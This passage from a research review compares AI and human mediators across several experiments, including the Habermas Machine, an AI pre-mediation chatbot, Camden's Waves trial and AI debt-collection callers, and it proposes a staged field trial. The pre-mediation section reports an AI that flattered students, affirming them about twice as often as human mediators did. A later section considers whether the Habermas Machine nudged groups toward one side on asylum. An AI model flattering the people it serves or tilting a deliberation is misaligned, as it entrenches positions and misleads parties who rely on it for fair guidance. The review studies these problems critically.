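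The seller's negative score fell from 0.24 to 0.18 around the AI mediator's messages, about a third of a standard deviation, but did not fall significantly around the human mediators' messages. The change differed significantly across the three conditions (p = 0.01), although the researchers do not report a direct test of the AI against the human mediators. Positive emotion rose from 0.09 to 0.14 after the AI's messages, but this change did not differ significantly across conditions (p = 0.11).

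People tend to cool down after an outburst, so negative emotion would likely fall somewhat even if a mediator did nothing. To check this, the researchers had GPT-5 mini mark the points in the unmediated disputes where it would have stepped in. Negative emotion did not fall significantly after those points, so cooling down probably doesn't explain the AI's result. This is a good control for the AI but a weaker one for the human mediators, who chose when to step in and may have picked calmer moments.

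To check the scores, the researchers asked 255 crowdworkers to rate a sample of 50 seller messages, with about five people rating each. The table shows how closely the model's scores matched the average human rating.

| Emotion | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Anger | 0.58 |
| Compassion | 0.44 |
| Joy | 0.32 |
| Sadness | 0.10 |
| Fear | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0.58 means that the model's anger scores account for about a third of the variance in the human ratings. Its fear scores had practically no relationship to the human ratings. When the researchers analysed the negative emotions one at a time, anger and fear showed the strongest differences between conditions (p = 0.07 for each), so part of the fall in "negative emotion" may be a fall in something that readers of the messages wouldn't recognise as fear. The sample was small, and averages of five ratings are noisy, so the true agreement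 is probably somewhat higher than these figures.

Errors that depend on the mediator are a more serious risk than random scoring errors, which would normally hide an effect rather than create one. GPT-4.1's input for scoring a seller's reply included the mediator's earlier message, so a soothing message might have made the reply look calmer than it was. The scores also have to add up to 1, so a seller who is still furious but answering a detailed question about shipping may score as more neutral. Researchers could remove the mediator's messages before scoring, or have people who don't know the condition rate the replies.

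Some evidence suggests that such scores measure something real. In KODIS, Hale and colleagues found that emotion scores from GPT-4o accounted for almost half of the variance in how participants felt about the process and the other party. When they fitted their statistical model to some disputes between Americans and tested it on others, it explained about 24 per cent of the variance, averaged over all four kinds of feeling measured. They had no human ratings of the emotions to compare with GPT-4o's scores.

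It is also unclear whether a mediator should try to reduce negative emotion. Hale and Gratch cite a survey in which most professional mediators said they encourage people to express their feelings freely. A seller who goes quiet may have calmed down or given up. Satisfaction ratings would help distinguish the two, but Hale and Gratch report none, even though the KODIS questionnaire was available.

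### Messages that onlookers prefer

Before anyone tested an AI mediator in live versions of this dispute, researchers asked people which interventions they preferred in written disputes. *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) used 50 invented disputes, each four messages long, over matters such as parcels, noise and property. For each dispute, one of the researchers and GPT-4o each chose one to three kinds of intervention from a list of 13, such as encouraging flexibility or suggesting a break. Another evaluator then compared the choices without knowing who had made them.

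The abstract reports that the AI's choices were better than or equal to the human ones in 62 per cent of cases. The AI won 22 comparisons, tied nine and lost 19. By the same counts, the human choices were better than or equal to the AI's in 56 per cent of cases, so the two did about equally well.

When the AI wrote messages using the kinds of intervention that the person had chosen, evaluators preferred its message in 60 per cent of disputes, preferred the human-written one in 16 per cent and rated the two equally in 24 per cent. But none of the writers or evaluators had training in mediation, and none was a native English speaker. Tan and colleagues point out that this may have favoured the AI and that evaluators may have given too much weight to grammar mistakes.

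In *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution*, Hale, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on recorded disputes from KODIS, and their 2026 paper gives the full results. Crowdworkers read the disputes and could step in with a message wherever they thought it necessary. Another 106 people each read one dispute and compared a crowdworker's intervention with GPT-4's, without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4's by 71 to 35 and rated it more likely to lead to a resolution, by 7.39 to 6.33 on a ten-point scale. The comparison covered only 20 disputes, all chosen because both mediators had decided to step in, so it did not test whether either could recognise when to stay silent.

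An onlooker's preference is poor evidence of whether a message would settle a dispute, because the onlooker has nothing at stake. A seller reading the same message has to decide whether to give up money and apologise to someone who has called them a liar. The seller may agree that the mediator is fair, tactful and articulate, and still refuse. All of these tests also stopped after the first intervention, although a mediator may have to respond to that refusal.

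Onlookers may also reward qualities that don't help settle disputes. Tan and colleagues found that evaluators marked human writers down for often proposing very specific solutions or saying who was at fault. Yet in the jersey experiment, Hale and Gratch counted specific trades as a strength of the AI. Both judgements are reasonable, but only an experiment that follows disputes to the end can show which approach produces more settlements.

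In the 98 live disputes with human mediators, the parties settled 81 per cent of the disputes where the mediator stepped in and 77 per cent of those where the mediator stayed silent, a difference well within chance. Intervening may achieve little, but the mediators may also have stepped in when a dispute was going badly, which could hide a benefit. The mediators rated their own performance higher than the buyers and sellers did.

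Hale and colleagues then asked GPT-4o where it would have stepped in. In the half of the disputes where the human mediator's timing was closest to the model's, 11 per cent ended in impasse, compared with 29 per cent in the other half (p = 0.08 in their regression). Disputes were also less likely to end in impasse when the mediator's reasons for stepping in matched the model's (p = 0.013). The researchers take this as a sign that AI mediators have promise. But easy disputes could produce the same pattern, because the mediator and the model would both mostly stay silent and the parties would settle anyway. The timing measure also adds up differences message by message, so long disputes can look less similar than short ones, and long disputes may be more likely to end in impasse.

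They concluded that a definite answer would require testing an AI mediator with two human disputants. The jersey experiment had only one, so it provided only partial evidence.

### Preparing people before they negotiate

Mediators often talk to each party alone before bringing them together, a stage called pre-mediation. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, tested whether an AI could do this as well as a person. Students imagined they were about to negotiate with two roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty prepared with an AI and 18 with a human mediator, in conversations of 8 to 10 minutes.

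The AI consisted of several modules, all running on GPT-4o. One predicted what the student cared about, another conducted the conversation, a third checked each message before the student saw it, and a fourth wrote a report for whoever would mediate later. Bergen and Kraus do not say how many human mediators there were, but describe them as professionals, which would make them a tougher comparison for the AI than the crowdworkers in the jersey experiment.

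Students rated themselves from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant rise.

| Measure | AI, before → after | Human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the mediator | 2.80 → 3.47* | 3.09 → 3.73* |
| Confidence in a good outcome for all | 3.27 → 4.07* | 3.18 → 3.91* |
| Confidence in negotiating | 3.53 → 3.87 | 2.91 → 3.82* |
| Prepared to stay true to principles | 3.60 → 4.07* | 4.09 → 4.27 |
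| Prepared for frustration | 3.13 → 3.73* | 2.91 → 3.36 |

Bergen and Kraus conclude that the two kinds of preparation were "broadly comparable" on these measures. They also write that the AI "uniquely" improved readiness for frustration, but the rise was 0.60 points with the AI and 0.45 with the human mediators. Only the increase with the AI was statistically significant, which is not evidence that the two increases differ. Neither kind of mediator made students feel significantly better prepared to understand their roommates.

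With groups of 20 and 18 people, an experiment has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which most researchers would call large. The human mediators could have been considerably better or worse than the AI without the study detecting it. The study also had no group that prepared alone, so the students might have gained as much confidence from 10 minutes of thinking by themselves.

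The printed averages suggest even fewer students answered the survey. If 20 people each answer with a whole number, their average has to be a multiple of 0.05, so it can't be 3.47. The averages in the AI column all fit 15 respondents, and those in the human column all fit 11. Unless each measure combined several questions, about a third of the answers seem to be missing.

The AI predicted students' preferences more accurately than the human mediators did. Its root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, was 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the humans, or 36 per cent lower. That skill could be valuable in a dispute like the one over the jersey, where the mediators received the parties' preferences in advance. But the human mediators had to hold the conversation and form their predictions at the same time, whereas the AI had a separate module for each task.

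The AI was also too agreeable. About 36.6 per cent of its messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 18.9 per cent of the human mediators' messages. Students who prepared with the AI then rated the three issues as slightly more important (by 0.20 points on average), while those who prepared with a person rated them as less important (by 0.36). Bergen and Kraus take this as a sign that flattery makes people more fixed in their positions and a good human mediator makes them more flexible. Their interpretation is plausible, and worrying for anyone who plans to prepare both sides of a dispute with a chatbot, but a student may also rate an issue as more important after understanding it better.

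Bergen and Kraus rewrote the instructions so that the AI would challenge vague answers and ask what the student would do if the plan failed. With 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8 per cent. Confidence in negotiating rose significantly, from 3.68 to 4.41, but the rise in trust, from 3.00 to 3.41, was not significant. They made the change to stop the issues from growing in importance, but they do not report whether it did.

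The roommates were fictional and none of the students went on to negotiate, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of preparation leads to a better agreement, or to any agreement. Researchers could test this by having three prepared students negotiate with each other and scoring the result with the points formula from the jersey dispute.

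## From paid study participants to disputes with real stakes

Most people in these experiments took part for pay and could forget the outcome once the session ended. In the simulated dispute over the jersey, a seller could lose at most a $3 bonus. People who bring a real dispute to a mediator may have a deposit, a job or a friendship at stake, which gives them reasons to behave differently. In their essay, Tessler and colleagues treat it as an open question whether people would deliberate in good faith if the political stakes were real.

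### Parties who gain by misstating their views

The Habermas Machine assumes that members write what they really think. Suppose that five people own flats in the same building and have to decide how much each will pay per year towards a new roof. Their honest preferences are £100, £200, £300, £400 and £500. A mediator who gives everyone equal weight proposes the average, £300. Now suppose that the owner who wants £500 tells the mediator that £1,000 is the right amount. The average becomes

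(100 + 200 + 300 + 400 + 1,000) / 5 = £400.

The lie has moved the proposal £100 closer to what this owner wants. An exaggeration moves this kind of proposal by the party's weight times the size of the exaggeration, here 0.2 × £500. In a dispute between two parties, each has a weight of one half, so the same exaggeration would move the proposal by £250. The owner who wants to pay £100 could retaliate by claiming to want to pay nothing, but that would only bring the average down to £380.

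This lie would not affect a mediator who proposed the middle figure, because £300 is in the middle whether the highest figure is £500 or £1,000. The Habermas Machine's ranked vote limits exaggeration in a similar way. But the machine works only from what members write, so an overstated opinion can change both the candidate statements and the predicted votes. Members can also exaggerate in the critique round. In the 2024 study, the revised statements gave the minority more than its proportional weight, so a member might learn that complaining changes the text. The members' own vote among the final statements is a check on this, but members can misreport their preferences in that vote too.

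A human mediator can ask the owner where the £1,000 figure comes from and whether a roofer has given a quote. The answers may expose a bluff, or a confident bluffer may convince the mediator. The jersey experiment could not show which is more likely, because its mediators received figures for the parties' priorities instead of having to ask about them.

Exaggeration is hard to detect in a single case because some people sincerely want to pay £1,000, but researchers have better ways to detect it across many cases.

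- They can assign the preferences themselves. Hakimov (2026), in *Online Dispute Resolution*, registered an experiment in which two sides each state how much they want of a fixed 100 points. Each also has an outside option, the number of points they get if they don't settle, which the other side can't see. The researchers know it, so they can compare what people claim with what they need.
- They can randomise the stakes. If half of the groups know that the statement will decide how real money is spent and half know that it won't, their honest opinions should be the same on average. More extreme opinions in the first half would be a sign of strategy.
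- They can replay the case. The machine can write for the same group again with one opinion toned down, which shows how much a given exaggeration would gain. A human mediator can't forget the first version, so this needs a second mediator.
- They can let people practise. Tessler and colleagues suspect that some participants would learn to manipulate the machine after using it repeatedly, and a session of three rounds gives them little time to do so.

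The essay also recommends red teaming, in which testers try to manipulate the system. Human mediators should face the same testers, because an organiser needs to know which of the two is easier to manipulate.

### Six other differences

In the 2024 study, group members could endorse a call for more spending on turnout without paying for any of it. People about to sign a binding settlement read the text differently. They look for what they would have to give up and what it leaves out, so they may refuse to sign the kind of vague wording that makes a statement easy to endorse. An experiment could give each group £100 and have an outsider spend it exactly as the group's statement directs, which would show groups that accepted a vague text what they had agreed to.

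In many disputes, the parties disagree about the facts. The buyer and the seller of the jersey disagree about what the listing said, and a mediator who repeats one version as true has taken a side. Language models can also generate made-up facts or legal rules. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Small Value Consumer Claims* (Tan, Paterson and Webb, 2025) examines this risk in the setting where people are least likely to have a lawyer to correct the mistake. To test for such errors, researchers could stage an event, so that they know what happened, and give the parties conflicting documents about it. They could then count the false claims in each mediator's proposals and how many the parties noticed.

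The members of a Habermas Machine group were strangers who would probably never deal with one another again. Neighbours and colleagues have old grievances, which may lead them to reject a fair proposal because of who benefits. They also have to keep dealing with one another, which gives them a reason to keep their word, or to refuse a small concession that might set a precedent. Researchers could recruit groups that already exist, such as housemates or the committee of a sports club, and let them choose a question they have to settle.

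Power is also unequal in many disputes. A company can wait six months for a hearing, but a former employee who needs the money may accept almost any offer now, and an equal vote doesn't change that. *An experiment on algorithmic mediation*, registered by researchers at York University and the University of Sydney, cites growing evidence that the informality of mediation can disadvantage less powerful people, particularly those marginalised by gender, race or ethnicity. A mediator that follows fixed rules might treat them more equally, or it might miss signs of intimidation that a person would notice. An experiment could randomly give one party a much better alternative to settling and compare how much the weaker party gets under each type of mediator.

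Negotiators often represent other people. A union official may privately think an offer is good but have to reject it because the members would feel betrayed. Private conversations with a mediator could be especially useful in such cases, since the official could admit to liking the offer without the employer hearing. But negotiators' ratings of their own agreement would no longer predict whether the parties settle. To recreate this pressure in a study, researchers could make each negotiator's bonus depend on whether three other people, who had seen none of the discussion, voted to accept the deal.

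Finally, for the 2024 study, Tessler and colleagues had a language model generate 10,000 questions. They reviewed these for safety, ethics, clarity and potential to provoke varied discussion, partly to avoid offensive comments, and kept about 5,500. The review was a responsible way to treat paid volunteers, but it may have removed the questions on which mediation is hardest. With informed consent and a moderator, a later study could include a random sample of the less dangerous rejected questions and test whether either mediator does worse on them.

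### The virtual citizens' assembly

The 2024 study included a virtual citizens' assembly as a step towards realism. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit organisation that recruits for such assemblies, selected 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socio-economic status and region. They attended three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. The procedure was the same as in the main experiments, except that every group discussed the same nine questions, three per session. The questions concerned immigration, the retirement age, prisons, Brexit, climate change, childcare, the minimum wage, national pride and the value of the internet.

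Participants endorsed the group statements about as strongly as the paid online volunteers had, and the group agreement index again rose significantly. The earlier results are therefore unlikely to have depended on the kind of person who signs up for online studies.

Because all the groups discussed the same nine questions, Tessler and colleagues could also check whether opinion shifted in the same direction across the whole assembly. They found some evidence that it did on five of the questions.

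| Position | Before | After | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% agree | 75% agree | below 0.001 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% agree | 51% agree | below 0.001 |
| Encourage national pride | 42% agree | 57% agree | below 0.05 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% agree | 85% agree | below 0.05 |
| Reach net zero | 75% agree | 80% agree | below 0.05 |
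| Provide free childcare from birth | 33% disagree | 41% disagree | 0.156 |

Opinion on Brexit didn't change. The analysis was exploratory, and only the shifts on prisons and asylum would clearly remain significant after a strict correction for testing nine questions. The shift on asylum is still large for a session of about an hour. If all 200 people answered, the number in favour rose by about 24, which turned a minority into a narrow majority.

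A change of that size on such a political subject raises the question of whether the machine pushed people toward one side. The researchers found no significant link between which way a group's statements leaned and which way the group moved, but their test counts only which side of the median opinion each statement falls on. A statement can match the median opinion and still present better arguments for one side. If the machine's statements on asylum favored the same side in this way for every group, all the groups would move in the same direction and the test could miss it.

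Groups with human mediators would have provided a better test. If they had also become more favourable to asylum seekers, the machine's bias would be an unlikely explanation. The assembly had no such groups, and none that discussed the questions without a mediator, so the shifts may have come from an hour of thinking about the subject or from a wish to seem generous.

The assembly also left out the stages in which citizens normally establish facts and question experts. Its members never spoke to one another, and no decision depended on its statements. The participants were therefore more like the public, but the situation was no closer to a real decision. The researchers also chose topics that participants in the training data had rated as highly important, so the machine had already been trained on them.

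### The Waves trial in Camden

Governments use AI in public consultations mostly for tasks other than mediation. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) summarises a joint study with the OECD that covers 50 cases in 22 countries. The most common uses were analysing large numbers of comments, answering citizens' questions and translating. Mediation is not among the study's nine categories, although facilitation comes close.

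One recent trial went further by combining mass participation with deliberation. Waves, a €1 million project led by the British think tank Demos, ran in the London borough of Camden from September 2025 to March 2026 and dealt with adult social care. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) describes four phases.

1. Over 1,200 residents wrote online about what would matter most if they or someone they loved needed care.
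2. The organisers invited a representative panel of 50 of them to online sessions with expert speakers. The 41 who attended proposed 71 actions.
3. Over 550 residents commented on the results so far.
4. Thirty panel members returned and agreed on what to expect from individuals, communities, care workers, the council and central government.

The panel set 73 per cent as its threshold for consensus, and its final expectations received between 83 and 97 per cent support, or 25 to 29 people if all 30 remaining members voted. The other 11 of the original 41 had not returned. If all 11 had voted against, which is unlikely, support would have been between 61 and 71 per cent, below the threshold. The expectations also include items such as "Act Respectfully & With Kindness", which few people would oppose under any procedure.

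Waves provides little evidence about AI mediation because Camden did not use the software feature that most resembled it. The platform used in the first phase could predict how residents would vote on one another's answers and identify likely points of consensus. The provider did not resolve the council's technical questions about this feature, so the council ignored the output.

The closest thing to a comparison is in Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, which describes two ways of running small discussions, compared informally and without random assignment. A trained facilitator led part of each conversation, and in another part participants ran the discussion themselves while software nudged those who hadn't spoken. In the sessions with self-run discussions, between 83 and 93 per cent agreed that they had opportunities to share their views. But there were long silences, and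 one participant said that two others "hardly said a word". Demos leaves open whether such groups can do without a human facilitator.

None of the four phases had a comparison group, so the trial can't show whether an ordinary consultation would have produced the same expectations. It also can't show how the project's cost compares with that of a conventional assembly, because nobody ran one on the same topic at the same time. The council had £31,500 to run the project, not counting staff time or evaluation. In *We Care* (2026), its report to the cabinet, Camden Council attributes the turnout to outreach and trusted local organisations and notes that technology alone does not guarantee participation. The council still prefers in-person or hybrid meetings to fully digital ones.

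The stakes were also lower than in a dispute. Officials recommended that the cabinet note the residents' expectations, which left the council free to decide what to do about them.

### Courts and online dispute resolution

No known randomised field trial compares an AI mediator with human mediators in real disputes, whether in courts, workplaces or consumer complaints. The nearest trials either test a tool that does not mediate or have not published results.

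Chandra, Chen and Nagarathinam (2025), in *The Impact of Online Dispute Resolution on the Judicial Outcomes in India*, randomly assigned 11,694 people with traffic fines to different kinds of help. Some could ask a chatbot questions, while the control group could message a human agent. Those with only the chatbot viewed about 0.1 more pages of the website on average. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the chatbot increased engagement without slowing the resolution of cases. But they measured how long people spent on the site, not how long cases took to resolve, and they don't report how many people settled or how many paid. The chatbot also only answered common questions, so it was closer to a help page than to a mediator.

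*Using AI in Small-loan Mediation* (Huang, Liu and Tang, 2024) describes a registered trial of 5,000 small-loan cases at a Chinese mediation centre. Its outcome measures are much better: time spent, number of sessions, settlement rate and debt collected. In a random half of the cases, the human mediator would see an AI's estimate of how likely a settlement was. People would mediate in both halves, so the trial would test AI as an adviser to mediators, not as a replacement. The estimates could also be self-fulfilling if mediators gave up early on cases with very low predicted chances of settlement.

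Companies already sell AI mediation. According to LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri v2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026), Dyspute.ai recommends its AI mediator for two-party disputes worth less than $25,000, and human mediators can follow a case and step in. Its pilot projects are only beginning to produce data from real cases, according to Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion*. Stanford University (2026) announced in August that its researchers would design and evaluate an AI-enabled dispute resolution system with the American Arbitration Association.

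Randomised trials in courts can fail for practical reasons. In *Online Dispute Resolution of Low-Level Court Proceedings*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2023) wanted to compare courts' online systems with having no such system. They could not arrange this, so they randomised who received information about the system instead. One of their two trials enrolled only one participant in several months. In the other, postcards about the system did not make people more likely to use it.

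### Promises made to a machine

The best field evidence on how people treat an agreement with a machine comes from debt collection. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender that used both AI and human callers to ask late borrowers to pay. This is not mediation, because a debt collector works for one side, but the borrowers had their own money at stake. The lender assigned some of them at random to AI or human callers, and the researchers followed them for a year.

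In the randomised part, AI called half of the borrowers until people took over on the sixth day. People called the other half throughout. By the fifth day, the first group had repaid less than the second, a gap equal to 12 per cent of the amount originally overdue. The gap shrank to 2 per cent by day 10 and 0.8 per cent by day 30, but barely narrowed over the next 11 months. Borrowers who had first dealt with the AI were also one to two percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments.

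Borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise the AI that they would pay, and less likely to keep the promises they made. The second result is more worrying for mediation. If only the most willing borrowers made promises to the AI, they should have kept them more often. Choi and colleagues suggest that people may not feel they owe a machine anything, or may feel less bad about breaking their word to one.

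These results may not apply directly to today's AI mediators. The AI callers dated from around 2021 and could not converse like a current language model. Human callers also made nearly one more call per day, which probably explains some of the initial gap in repayment. In mediation, the parties make their promises to each other, so the machine's involvement may matter less. Even so, the results show that a study could miss an important difference if it ends when people agree.

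### How to judge the mediation of real disputes

In a real dispute, endorsement matters less than what the parties do afterwards. The parties and whoever pays for the mediation can learn most of what they need to know from four outcomes.

| Outcome | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | Agreements as a share of all disputes | A mediator can raise it by pressing the weaker party |
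| Compliance | Payments and other promises that the parties kept by a fixed date | A mediator can raise it by settling only easy cases |
| Cost | Software, mediators, supervision and the parties' own time | Failed mediation passes its costs on to the court |
| Return to court | New claims or enforcement requests within, say, a year | Some people give up even though the other side broke its word |

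A high settlement rate isn't always good. In Hakimov's experiment, each side's outside option, the points it gets by walking away, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. In half of all pairs, the two options add up to more than 100, so no division of the 100 points can give both sides as much as their outside options. A mediator who settled every dispute would therefore, in half of them, leave at least one side worse off than if it had walked away.

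Studies have to measure compliance as a share of all disputes, not just the settled ones. Suppose an AI mediator settles 60 per cent of its disputes and the parties keep 70 per cent of those agreements, while human mediators settle 50 per cent and the parties keep 90 per cent. The AI settles more disputes, but only 42 per cent of its disputes end in an agreement the parties keep, compared with 45 per cent for the human mediators.

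### A test in three stages

The first stage would put real money at stake in the laboratory. Two people would divide a sum large enough to matter to them, perhaps £50. Each would have a private outside option, as in Hakimov's experiment. Researchers would randomly assign each pair to an AI mediator, a professional mediator or no mediator, and let both kinds of mediator question each party privately. Because the researchers would know the outside options, they could measure exaggeration, missed deals and bad deals directly. Some pairs should have unequal outside options, and some should negotiate on behalf of others. If professionals settled 60 per cent of disputes and researchers wanted to rule out that the AI's settlement rate was more than 10 percentage points lower, they would need about 380 disputes for each kind of mediator.

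If the AI passed, the second stage would use real, low-value disputes, such as those over unpaid invoices, deposits or faulty goods. A court or company would assign each case at random to an AI or a human mediator, and anyone assigned to the AI could switch to a person at any time. The trial should exclude cases involving violence or threats, and a human should check every AI-mediated agreement before it becomes binding. Mediation should start automatically unless a party objects, since Danser and colleagues' experience suggests that few people will volunteer.

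Fairness requires that parties be allowed to switch from the AI to a human mediator, but switching complicates the analysis. Suppose 100 disputes are assigned to the AI, and the parties in the 30 most difficult ones ask for a person. The AI settles 50 of the remaining 70, and human mediators settle 10 of the 30. Another 100 disputes go to human mediators from the start, and 60 settle. Both groups have a settlement rate of 60 per cent, but counting only the disputes that stayed with the AI would raise its rate to 71 per cent. Researchers should therefore compare the groups as originally assigned, including the disputes that switched, and report the number of switches as a separate result.

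That number may fall as people gain experience. In *Mediating under the Shadow of AI* (2025), a web experiment with 1,000 participants, many were sceptical of AI in court mediation at first, but much less so after trying the process and seeing a proposed settlement. The participants had no dispute of their own, so a trial should record when people switch and why.

The third stage would follow the same disputes for at least a year. Researchers would check whether the money arrived on time, whether either party went back to court, and whether they were still dealing with each other. To have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference in lasting agreements, they would need about 1,550 disputes per mediator. Huang and colleagues planned for 2,500 in each half of their trial, so this sample size is feasible for a large mediation centre.

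The company will probably have replaced the model before the year-long follow-up ends. Whenever the Chinese lender upgraded its AI callers, it ran the old and new versions side by side for a time and assigned cases to them at random. A mediation service could do the same with each new model and keep sending a small random share of cases to human mediators, so that the comparison stays current.
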